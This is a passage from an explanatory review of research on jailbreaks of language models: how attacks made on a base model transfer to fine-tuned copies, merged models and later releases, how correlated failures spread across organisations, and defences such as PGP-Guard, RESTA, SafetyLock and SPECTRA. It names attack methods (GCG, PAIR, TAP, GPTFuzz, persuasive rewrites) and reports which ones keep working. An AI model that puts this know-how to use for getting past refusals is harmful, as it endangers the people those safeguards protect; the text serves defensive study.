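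Suppose a single number represents those activations, and the base model refuses whenever it is above 0. One attack prompt lowers the number to −0.1 and another to −2, so both work. If fine-tuning then raises the number by 0.3 for both prompts, the first ends at 0.2 and fails, while the second ends at −1.7 and still works. If the activations behave this way, a stronger attack should lose fewer prompts in transfer, as the targeted attack did.

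Research on other models supports part of this account. Angell, Brinkmann and He compared 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025). They called two models similar if prompts that lay close together in one model's activations also lay close together in the other's. No highly similar pair had low jailbreak transfer, and a jailbreak's strength predicted its transfer better between similar models than between dissimilar ones. Some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer, so shared representations seem to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

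Attack prompts that fail to transfer may be too closely fitted to the model they came from. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted parts of an attack prompt to measure each part's effect on how a model interpreted the user's intent. In Llama-2-7B, the text added by the standard attack accounted for 63% of the effect and largely masked the harmful words. In Llama-2-13B, it accounted for only 35%, and the harmful words again influenced the model's interpretation. The larger model isn't a copy of the smaller one, so the two differ more than a base model and its copy would.

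Tan and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a linear probe. They recorded the base model's activations on attack prompts and trained the probe to predict from them which prompts would also work on fine-tuned copies. They then tested the probe on a copy not used to train it. For Llama-2-7B, the probe was right at least about 75% of the time from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even when the test copy was fine-tuned for maths and the copies used in training were not.

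Whether 75% accuracy is better than guessing depends on the mix of test prompts. About 24% of the standard prompts transferred for this base model, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 76% of the time. The paper describes balancing the test set for a companion probe, and if this probe's test set was also balanced, guessing would score 50%. The team also chose layers for the attack using a permutation test, which compares a probe with ones trained on shuffled labels, so the result is unlikely to be pure guesswork.

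It is less certain what the probe detects, because the labelling formula puts prompts that fail on the base model in the same class as prompts that work there but not on the copy. If the data contained many prompts that fail on the base model, the probe could do well just by recognising which prompts work on that model.

Probes that predicted transfer well didn't always guide attacks well. Two nonlinear probes predicted transfer slightly better than the linear one, with accuracies of 83% and 81%, but attacks guided by them transferred only 3% and 2% of the time. Following the linear probe's direction does seem to help an attack, but the probe's accuracy alone is little evidence of why prompts transfer.

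### The same attack on video models

If attacks transfer because fine-tuning preserves the base model's representations, they should transfer best when the shared part of the model is left unchanged. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough test, with attacks on four systems that find and label actions in videos. All four use VideoMAE, a public model that turns video into activations. Three keep VideoMAE's weights frozen and train only the parts added on top, while the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes it.

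The attacker uses the public VideoMAE to compute tiny, nearly invisible pixel changes that disturb VideoMAE's activations as much as possible. The table gives each system's detection score on one dataset; a perfect score is 100.

| System | VideoMAE weights | No attack | Standard attack | Lu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | frozen | 50.4 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| TriDet | frozen | 49.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
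| DyFaDet | frozen | 49.9 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| AdaTAD | fine-tuned | 53.2 | 19.2 | 4.1 |

Under the standard attack, AdaTAD, the fine-tuned system, kept 36% of its score, while the frozen systems kept about 14%. This fits the explanation, although AdaTAD also differs from the others in design. Fine-tuning gave little protection against a better attack, and the strongest version cut AdaTAD's score to 3.05.

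Lu and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning weakens transfer. The attack chooses its pixel changes by multiplying together how sensitive each stage of the model is to its input. If two stages of the base model have sensitivities of 2 and 3, the attacker calculates a total of 6. If fine-tuning changes them to 2.1 and 3.2, the true total is 6.72. In a real model each sensitivity is a large table of numbers, so the best direction for the attack changes as well as its size. The small errors compound from stage to stage, which makes the attacker's pixel changes slightly wrong for the fine-tuned copy.

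The comparison with jailbreaks is limited because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to swap whole tokens when editing text. The attacks on video systems also only had to cause wrong labels, whereas jailbreaks have to overcome refusals. Still, both studies found that fine-tuning weakens a standard attack much more than one designed to transfer.

### Does it have to be the right base model?

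A prompt that breaks the base model does not always break its copies. Between 44% and 64% of the standard prompts that broke a base model failed on its copies, as did 11% to 33% of the targeted ones. An attacker who can break the base model is still likely to break its copies, because they can prepare many prompts and need only one to work.

An attack prompt may succeed on a copy because fine-tuning has made the copy stop refusing, rather than because the attack carried over from the base model. Tan and colleagues didn't subtract the copies' compliance with unmodified requests, but this made little difference because both the base models and the copies complied with close to 0% of them. That rate is a little surprising, given that Cao and colleagues' Alpaca copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered at least a third of harmful requests. AdvBench's blunt requests and the gentle training of Tan's copies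 may explain the difference. On copies as weak as Cao's, many attack prompts would appear to transfer even though the copy would have answered the request without them.

Prompts made on a base model other than the copy's own often worked too, which is a more serious problem for the inheritance claim. The matching base model gave clearly better results with the standard attack, but many mismatched pairs still had transfer success rates above 60% with the targeted attack. Prompts made on Qwen-7B even worked better on a copy of DeepSeek-7B than on the copy of Qwen-7B. Prompts made on Llama-2-13B transferred worst, with an average success rate of about 37% on copies of other base models.

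An attack's success is evidence of inheritance only to the extent that prompts made on the copy's own base model succeed more often than prompts made on an unrelated model. Suppose prompts made on the hospital's base model succeed against its copy 75% of the time, and prompts made on an unrelated model succeed 60% of the time. Inheritance then accounts for 15 percentage points, and the other 60 reflect weaknesses that many chat models share. Keeping the base model's name secret would lower an attacker's success rate by at most 15 points.

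Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated inherited weaknesses from general ones more cleanly. They started with 75 pretrained-only models of 1 billion parameters each, produced by three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They then trained each model twice to follow instructions and refuse, with the examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models. They tested all 150 on 3,212 public jailbreak prompts, sampling 20 answers per prompt from each model.

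| What two models share | Correlation between their success rates, prompt by prompt | How often the second model breaks on the first model's worst prompts, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The "worst prompts" are the tenth that broke the first model most often. Shared ancestry made little difference to these prompts, since a model with different pretraining data broke on them 91.9% as often. Sharing a pretraining run mattered much more for predicting which particular combinations of jailbreak template and request would work. Some templates work on nearly everything and some requests are easy to get answered, so the team subtracted both effects on a subset of prompts. The gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs on the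 same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

The judge in this study missed many refusals. It gave an average success rate of 52.8%, which a check against human labels lowered to 27.8%. Errors that recur across models could make unrelated models look more alike than they are. But the advantage of a shared run also appeared in the human labels for four of the models, so the judge's errors are not its only cause.

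These models differ somewhat from the hospital's and the law firm's copies. They split before any safety training, which should make inherited weaknesses harder to find, but were then trained on identical data, which should have the opposite effect. The prompts also came from public collections, whereas an attacker who tailors prompts to one base model, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, may gain more from having the right one.

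*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found stronger dependence on the base model. The team attacked merged models, which combine the weights of several copies without further training. They prepared their targeted attack on a merger of three copies and tested it on a merger of the two others. Across six base models, all from 2023 and 2024, the merged models answered none of the unmodified requests. A standard attack made on the base model succeeded 11–24% of the time, compared with 61–89% for the targeted attack. The targeted attack did substantially worse on mergers built from a different base model.

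Inheritance can't explain all of that result either, because the individual copies were much less vulnerable to the attack than the merged models were. Merging apparently adds a weakness of its own, or the attack exploits something specific to merged models. Zhe and colleagues also count every prompt that succeeds on the target, even if it failed on the source, so their rates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

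A copy can also avoid its base model's weaknesses if its maker trains against them. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B complied with 46% of 9,938 attack prompts. Training an adapter to make successful jailbreaks look like unsuccessful ones in the model's activations reduced this to 7%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. *Snare* (2026) reports that attack text made on base models never worked on their LoRA versions. Those adapters appear to be part of the paper's own defence, so the result is weak evidence about a copy trained only for an ordinary task, such as a hospital's model trained on discharge summaries.

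### Defences against transferred attacks

Tan and colleagues tried six existing defences against their targeted attack. One rejects prompts to which a language model assigns a low probability. Another adds examples of refusals to each prompt, and a third adds a reminder to behave responsibly. Two others change the fine-tuning data, one by adding safety examples and the other by adding descriptions of the user's intent. The last, Circuit Breaker, trains an adapter to disrupt activations linked to harmful answers. The table also includes the team's own defence, PGP-Guard.

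| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 67.2% | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| Improbable-text filter | 69.6% | 67.2% | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| Refusal examples in the prompt | 67.4% | 64.4% | 74.0% | 85.2% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 64.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Safety examples in training | 66.6% | 51.6% | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Intent descriptions in training | 58.8% | 47.4% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
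| Circuit Breaker | 54.6% | 52.0% | 61.6% | 66.8% |
| PGP-Guard | 18.2% | 23.4% | 28.0% | 31.2% |

The filter had no effect because the attack prompts read like ordinary text. The other five existing defences helped somewhat, but the best of them still left transfer success rates of 47–67% across all eight families. PGP-Guard reduced these rates to 16–34%.

PGP-Guard changes the base model before fine-tuning in two ways that shouldn't affect its output. It reorders the hidden units, the computing elements inside each layer. It also rescales pairs of numbers in the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Multiplying one number by ten and dividing its partner by ten, for example, keeps their product the same. The hospital keeps the exact changes secret and fine-tunes from the altered weights. According to Tan and colleagues, this gives the copy different internal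 representations from those the attacker studied.

That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the altered base model responds to any text an attacker sends exactly as the public one does. The prompts that broke the public model must therefore break the altered one just as often, so all of the protection has to arise during fine-tuning.

Reordering the base model's hidden units before fine-tuning would not protect the hospital's copy. Each hidden unit keeps its own connections when it moves, and training computes the same update for it in its new position. With the same data in the same order, the hospital would end up with the same copy as without the reordering, except for the order of its hidden units. Apart from tiny rounding differences, that copy would give the same answers to every prompt, including the attacker's.

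Rescaling the weights before fine-tuning could push the copy further from its base model, because widely used training methods such as Adam move weights by similar amounts regardless of their size. Suppose two weights are both 1, so their product is 1, and a training step adds 0.01 to each. The product becomes about 1.02. If the weights are first rescaled to 10 and 0.1, their product is still 1, but the same step raises it to 10.01 × 0.11, or about 1.10, a change five times as large. But if larger changes were enough to stop the attack, raising the learning rate should have helped too, and in the team's own tests it didn't.

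The rescaled model might also not be exactly equivalent to the original. These base models keep track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers inside each attention layer. Rescaling these numbers preserves the model's behaviour only if both numbers in a pair get the same factor, and the paper's equations don't require that. If the factors differed, the defence would have slightly damaged the model before fine-tuning, and the copy would have learned to compensate.

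The protected copies of Llama-2-7B remained useful. Their accuracy on school maths was 29.3%, compared with 28.3% without the defence, and the share of coding answers with valid syntax fell by 3 to 4 points. The protection lasts only while the altered weights stay secret. Tan and colleagues accept that someone who obtained them could approximate the changes. Attackers who guessed at random did somewhat better than those who ignored the defence, and their best results over ten tries averaged 29.9% across copies of three base models.

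The team applied the reordering and rescaling together, so the published results don't show which one matters. Testing one copy with only the reordering and another with only the rescaling would settle that. Running the targeted attack directly on a protected copy would also help. If it succeeded as often as on an unprotected copy, PGP-Guard would have changed which prompts break the copy without making it harder to break.

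## When copies and successive versions fail together

A defence that only changes which prompts break a copy does little for that copy's owner, because an attacker can look for new prompts. It could help other organisations, though, because a prompt that breaks one copy would be less likely to break theirs. The damage an attack does across many organisations depends on both how often each copy fails and how often the copies fail on the same input.

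### Correlated failure

Two copies have correlated failures if an attack that works on one is more likely than other attacks to work on the other. Suppose 100 organisations run copies of the same base model, and an attack picked at random has a probability of 0.2 of working on any given copy. At one extreme, each attack works on its own random selection of copies. At the other, a fifth of attacks work on every copy and the rest work on none. The average attack breaks 20 copies either way, but the spread around that average is very different:

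variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If an attack has a 20% chance of working on any one of 100 copies, the number of copies it breaks has a variance of 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 when failures are independent (correlation 0) and 16 × 100 = 1,600 when they are fully shared (correlation 1). The standard deviations are 4 and 40. With independent failures, most attacks break between 12 and 28 copies and practically none breaks all 100, whereas one in five does when failures are fully shared. Even a correlation of 0.1 between copies raises the variance to about 174, roughly eleven times the independent figure.

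A high average failure rate is different from correlated failure. Suppose there are 100 copies, and an attack works on each with probability 0.9, independently. Attacks would break an average of 90 copies each, which would be disastrous, but knowing that one copy had failed would not help predict whether another would. If the probability were 0.01 and the copies always failed together, attacks would break an average of only one copy each, but one attack in 100 would break every copy.

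Transfer success rates mix the two problems. In the earlier example, 45 of 100 prompts broke the base model, 30 broke the hospital's copy and 24 broke both. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, about 13.5 prompts would have broken both (45% of 30). The extra 10.5 reflect a correlation of 0.46 between the two models' failures.

The hospital's own risk is 20% whether failures are independent or shared. Correlation matters more to a body responsible for several organisations, such as a health authority that plans to use one hospital's system as a backup for another's. An attack would break both hospitals' copies 4% of the time if they failed independently and 20% of the time if they always failed together.

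### Attacks between federated participants

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only the weight changes to a server, which combines them. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when one participant uses its own model to attack the others. The work dates from 2022 and concerns classifiers, which sort photographs or news articles into categories, so it is only an analogy for copies of a language model.

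The attacker, one of 40 participants, makes small changes to an input that push its own model towards a wrong answer, then sends the altered input to another participant. The team compared three ways of training. In the first, all participants end up with the same model. In the second, each trains alone. In the third, called personalised learning, they train three models together and each uses its own weighted mixture of them. The table gives the share of inputs that the victim classified correctly. The last column covers attacks that an outsider prepared on a separately trained model.

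| Task | Training | No attack | Attack by a participant | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | one shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | each alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | personalised | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| News articles | one shared model | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| News articles | each alone | 79% | 23% | 48% |
| News articles | personalised | 76% | 26% | 48% |

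When participants share one model, the attacker already has the victim's exact weights, and the attack reduced the victim's accuracy to zero. The photograph classifiers that participants trained alone lost only 5 points of accuracy under attack, but they misclassified most photographs even without an attack because each participant had few examples.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If all mistakes are equally harmful, participants who train alone get more correct answers on the photographs only when attacks make up more than about 62% of inputs. For personalised models, the threshold is about 57%. Few organisations face that many attacks. But a mistake that an attacker chose, such as a spam filter passing a fraudulent invoice, may do far more harm than an ordinary one, and then the threshold is much lower. On the news articles, participants who trained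 alone did better both with and without attacks.

The team also let participants train the shared model further on their own data, which is the closest match to what the hospital does. With more rounds of this local tuning, attacks transferred less and less, but accuracy eventually fell because the models overfitted each participant's small dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore already provides some diversity, but tuning further for security can reduce accuracy.

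### What detectors have in common

Copies of one base model share an architecture, pretraining data and starting weights, so comparing copies alone can't show which of these makes them fail together. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated some of these factors. They trained 60 detectors of faked or manipulated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or for face recognition) and five training sets. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake images to make the detector classify them as genuine, then tested the altered images on the other 59.

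The table shows how many percentage points sharing a property added to the attack success rate when the team compared otherwise matched detectors. Unlike AutoAttack, CW-EOT looks for changes that still work after slight rotation, movement or noise.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
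| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Both attacks transferred more between models that shared pretraining, so fine-tuning for a new task didn't remove the weaknesses that came from pretraining. The size of the effect depended on the attack, so two models may fail together on one kind of attack and separately on another.

The pretraining figures probably understate the similarity between sibling copies. In about six out of seven of those matched comparisons, the two detectors had different architectures, so they can't have started from the same weights. They shared the pretraining data and task, while the hospital's and the law firm's copies also started from the same weights.

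Averages across pairs of detectors also understated the risk. On average, an attack made on one detector fooled another 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. But when Mamede and colleagues gave the attacker every altered version of an image and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 96.4%. It was still 64.5% when they excluded versions made on detectors with the target's architecture or its full training set. Both rates are upper bounds, since a real attacker would need a way to find out which version works. Still, they show that low transfer from one randomly chosen model is poor evidence that a target is safe.

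### When the defence is what copies share

A defence can lower each model's failure rate and still make the remaining failures more correlated. Developers usually harden a classifier through adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Kim and colleagues applied this to the shared photograph classifier. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 77% against outsiders' attacks but reached only 30% against other participants' attacks. Personalised models with the same hardening did better against participants' attacks (48%) and worse on ordinary photographs (66%, compared with 80%).

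Participants who share a model share its weaknesses. Less obviously, separately trained models may come to share weaknesses because their developers hardened them in the same way. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this in *Defense That Attacks*, using image classifiers of many architectures. They created attacks on small models and measured the accuracy of larger ones under those attacks.

| Attack made on | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of standard targets |
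|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Hardened models | 13.2% | 26.6% |

Hardening helped against attacks from standard models, but hardened targets did worst against attacks from other hardened models. This is probably because adversarial training steers models towards the same visual features, so changes that disturb those features affect all the models. Testing a hardened model only with attacks made on standard models would therefore make it look more secure than it is.

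The attacker in that experiment could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) that changes this large can spoil an image for any model, which makes unrelated failures look shared. When they allowed changes of only 4 levels, attacks transferred among four hardened classifiers 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks on the same classifiers succeeded 14–42% of the time. Adversarial training did correlate failures, but the damage was modest under this stricter limit.

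The results were much worse for purifiers, which try to clean an attacker's changes out of an image before a classifier sees it. Attacks made through one purifier also got past eight others, with an average success rate of 80.4%. The team put all nine purifiers in front of the same unhardened classifier to isolate the purifiers' effect, and reports that attacks made through weak purifiers did not transfer well to stronger ones. The 80.4% figure still applies to organisations that put different purifiers in front of the same model, but it may be lower for those whose models also differ.

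Neither study tested refusal training in language models, so their numbers don't apply to the hospital's copy. Their results are still a reason to be careful about treating similar defences as independent. If the hospital and the law firm each add a filter built on the same principle, one attack may get through both.

### Old attacks on new releases

Successive versions of a model can also share failures. An attack may keep working from one release to the next, or it may stop working and then work again in a later release. Anyone who stopped testing for it would miss its return.

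An attack's success rate can stay the same across two versions of a model even if different prompts work on each. If 20 of 100 prompts break the old version and 20 break the new one, anywhere from 0 to 20 prompts could break both. Testers can replay a fixed set of prompts and record which ones work each time. They can also rerun an attack method that writes new prompts for each version, which shows whether the method still works even if particular wordings don't.

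Liu, Cong and colleagues reran three jailbreak methods on successive GPT, Llama and Qwen releases in *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which they have since extended to newer models. GPTFuzz randomly changes jailbreaks written by people, while PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite prompts in response to the target's replies. The table gives the share of prompts that each version of GPT-4 rejected.

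| Attack | June 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 20.6% | 33.8% | 53.7% | 13.7% |
| PAIR | 50.0% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 63.4% |
| TAP | 62.5% | 69.4% | 78.7% | 71.9% |
| None (plain forbidden questions) | 53.7% | 91.2% | 85.0% | 69.4% |

Resistance to all three attacks improved for two releases and then fell, and the last version resisted GPTFuzz less well than the first. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern, rejecting 14.4%, 56.2% and then 25.0% of GPTFuzz prompts. But GPT-4o improved against all three attacks over its 2024 releases, so updates sometimes help. The percentages are a rough measure of attack strength, since the June 2023 version rejected TAP prompts more often than plain forbidden questions.

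An attack might work again on a later version because developers loosened safety training that had harmed the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on about 20,000 safety examples, and the share of TAP prompts it rejected rose from 15.6% to 90.6%. But its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 83.8% to 52.2%, close to guessing. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI loosened GPT-4's safety training for this kind of reason.

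More recently, *JailMeter* (July 2026) reran 11 old jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models in a family were generally less vulnerable. It also found that small models sometimes resist a complicated jailbreak only because they can't follow it well enough to produce anything harmful. An attack that failed on one model might therefore work on a more capable successor.

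*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested four older attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using 50 AdvBench requests, and all four scored 0%. The paper's own newer attack sometimes worked, though much less often than on the models in its main tests in May. The provider's service blocked some of the older attacks before they reached the model. An organisation that runs a copy on its own servers doesn't get this kind of protection.

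Other attacks have persisted. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, although the researchers didn't measure how often. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran the same 726 prompts, half of them with images, on four models and their successors, and had people rate the answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had, probably in part because they refused outright much less often. The Pixtral and Qwen successors did slightly better than their predecessors.

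*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of an attack coming back. It covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counts as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree. One method, PAP, rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
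|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (repeated rewriting) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fixed templates had almost stopped working on the two models they were tested on. TAP still worked on all three models. Persuasion almost stopped working on Fable 5, but then succeeded on Fable 5.1 at more than twice its original rate.

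Some of that return may be due to a change in the attacker. Franco used one open model to write the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one for Fable 5.1, and the newer model may write more persuasive attacks. Running it against Fable 5 would settle the question. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges the same general problem in the benchmark's earlier releases, where evaluation choices could change scores even when the models stayed the same.

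Comparing only the oldest and newest versions of a model would miss an attack that works only on the versions in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the security of code that models write. Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models all narrowed the gap between working code and secure code from their first version to their newest, but the gap had widened in the middle versions, so anyone who built on one of those got a model with a wider gap.

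The hospital's copy doesn't improve when the developer releases a better model, so attacks that no longer work on the newest release may keep working at the hospital for years. But switching to the new model may bring back an attack that the hospital's current copy resists. When many organisations switch at about the same time, they all acquire that weakness at once. The hospital should therefore keep a record of every attack that has ever worked and rerun them all on each new version, including those that failed on the previous one.

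### Is deliberate diversity worth the cost?

A supplier could deliberately make copies different so that they are less likely to fail together. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes this for classifiers. The seller gives each buyer a slightly different model, so that an attack one buyer develops on its copy is unlikely to work on another's. Training every copy separately would be expensive, so the goal is to generate many variants quickly from one original.

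Organisations could also use different base models. Suppose half of the 100 organisations move to a second base model, an attack works on each base model with probability 0.2, and all copies of a base model still fail together. If the two base models fail independently, the chance that an attack breaks all 100 copies falls from 20% to 4%. But the chance that it breaks at least 50 copies rises from 20% to 36%, because the attacker now has two targets. The average number of copies broken is still 20.

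Diversity therefore helps when many simultaneous failures would be much worse than the same number spread out, as with hospitals that serve as one another's backup. It is harmful when an attacker needs only one failure. If the 100 organisations shared a patient database that any compromised copy could read in full, a second base model would nearly double the risk.

The benefit shrinks if the base models share weaknesses, as many chat models do. If an attack that works on one has a 60% chance of working on the other, all 100 copies fail 12% of the time instead of 4%. The deepfake results suggest that a second model with different pretraining and a different architecture should help more than another fine-tune of the same one. Keeping half the organisations on an older release of the same model would be cheaper and would protect them from weaknesses that return in the new release, but not from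 attacks that work on both.

Attackers can also respond to diversity by collecting copies. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) considers attackers who combine what they learn from several buyers' versions of a model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, attacks on personalised models succeeded more often when up to three participants averaged their changes to the same input. Adversarial training largely prevented this, so diversity worked best in that experiment when combined with such training.

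The most visible drawback of using different models is lower accuracy, as with the photograph classifiers, but the extra testing may be a larger one. A supplier that gives 100 clients the same model can run 800 test prompts on it, and if every answer is harmless, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 0.4%, as in the hospital's test. With 100 different models, the same number of prompts allows only eight per model, and eight harmless answers would rule out only failure rates above about 31%. The supplier would need 80,000 prompts to test every model as thoroughly as the single shared one.

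Maintenance work grows in the same way. The supplier can apply one repair to all identical copies but has to check it on each variant, and clients on another base model may need a different repair. Switching models is also slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing a single embedded model would take up to six months.

For most suppliers, making 100 deliberately different copies is not worthwhile, because each would be less accurate or less thoroughly tested than one common model, and an attacker with several of them could regain much of the advantage that the differences took away. Two well-tested base models are easier to justify for organisations that rely on each other as backups, since adding the second roughly doubles the testing but removes much of the risk that they all fail at once. A hospital with no such arrangement gains little from using a different model from other hospitals, and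 should choose whichever model does best in its own tests.

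## One repair applied to many copies

A supplier can repair identical models by repairing one and distributing it. Fine-tuned copies differ from one another, but those that stop refusing harmful requests can usually still tell them from harmless ones. A repair may therefore only need to strengthen something that every copy inherited. If so, someone could develop the repair once on the base model and add it to each copy without retraining. Researchers call such a repair a safety patch.

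### Patching, steering and retraining

The simplest patch is arithmetic on weights. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, made a deliberately unsafe version of Llama-2-7B-Chat and subtracted its weights from those of the original. The difference is a "safety vector", which their method, RESTA, adds to fine-tuned copies:

repaired copy = copy + γ × (safe base model − unsafe version)

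The method assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights both towards the new task and backwards along the safety vector. Adding the vector should undo the backward movement. The strength of the patch, γ, is set to 0.5.

The team tested RESTA on copies trained for code, for maths, and for general instructions in three languages. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in copies made with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned ones. Each group needed only one safety vector.

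Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called SafetyLock, which works on attention heads, the small units inside each attention layer. The team fitted a linear probe to every head in the base model and kept the heads that best separated safe answers from unsafe ones (24 in Llama-3-8B). For each of these heads, they averaged the difference between its activations on the two kinds of answer. SafetyLock adds these averages to the activations of the same heads in a fine-tuned copy.

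SafetyLock took 2 to 10 minutes to find the directions for each base model and less than a hundredth of a second to attach them to a copy. Zhu and colleagues report that the attack success rate on fine-tuned copies fell from 54.24% to 0.03%, in experiments with models of up to 123 billion parameters. But SafetyLock adds the same amount to the activations for every prompt, so it also pushes harmless requests towards refusal.

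The third option is brief retraining. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained damaged copies ten times on a single example of a refusal. The table shows attack success rates for copies fine-tuned on three harmless tasks: database queries, school maths and dialogue summaries.

| Base model | Base model's rate | Copies before repair | Copies after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
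| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6–30.9% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4–45.2% | 16.4–18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5–33.9% | 9.1–10.3% |

The repair changed the copies' scores on their own tasks by at most 0.3 points. Ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, lowered the attack success rate on a copy of GPT-4.1 from 12.4% to 0%. One example refusal can replace many because different refusals change the weights in nearly the same directions. The choice of refusal still matters. On a badly damaged Llama-2 copy, a refusal about malware left an attack success rate of 16.4%, while a general refusal about bypassing security checks left 0%.

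Zhang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, an obvious risk when a model is trained repeatedly on the same refusal. Operators can share the method, but each has to apply it by training its own copy.

### How SPECTRA changes the weights

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, presented SPECTRA, a weight patch designed to act mainly on harmful requests. It changes one or two tables of weights in a single layer of the copy:

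W' = W + αrrᵀΠW

- W is the copy's original table of weights, and W' is the repaired one.
- r is the base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1.
- rᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row. Multiplying it by a set of activations gives the distance they extend along r.
- Π is a filter. To build it, the team runs harmful prompts through the copy and finds the directions in which W's output is strongest. Π keeps the part of any output that lies in those directions and removes the rest.
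- α sets the strength of the patch.

If the original table turns an input x into the output h = Wx, the repaired table produces

h' = h + α(rᵀΠh)r

The part in brackets is a single number that measures how much refusal signal remains after filtering. The patch adds r in proportion to that number, so it amplifies an existing signal, whereas SafetyLock adds a fixed amount.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, r is (0.6, 0.8), Π keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, and α is 0.1. A harmful request produces the output (5, 1), which the filter reduces to (5, 0). The component of this along r is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the patch adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 times r. A harmless request produces (0.5, 4), which the filter reduces to (0.5, 0). Its component along r is 0.3, so the patch adds 0.03 times r, a tenth as much. Without the filter, the components would be 3.8 and 3.5, and both requests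 would get almost the same push towards refusal.

The push is mathematically guaranteed to be proportional to the filtered signal, but the signal isn't guaranteed to be small for harmless requests. In the Llama-2 copies, Π kept 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 dimensions, so it is a fairly loose filter. Chhabra and colleagues found that the filtered signal was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones at the last token of the prompt, from which the model generates its first word. However, they measured only the signal's size, not its sign. If a jailbreak made the signal negative, the same update would push the copy further from refusing.

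### Which refusal direction to use

A copy also has its own refusal direction, which could be strengthened instead of the base model's. Chhabra and colleagues compared the two on a medical copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. They left out Π for this test and injected each direction into the full weight matrices of layer 13, where they had found the copy's own direction.

The table shows attack success rates. The GCG attack searches for extra text to add to a prompt. A decoding attack changes how the model picks its next token, and the team ran it with and without the model's usual chat format.

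| Direction injected | GCG | Decoding attack, no chat format | Decoding attack, chat format | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 18.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Base model's | 4% | 10.8% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Copy's own | 25% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
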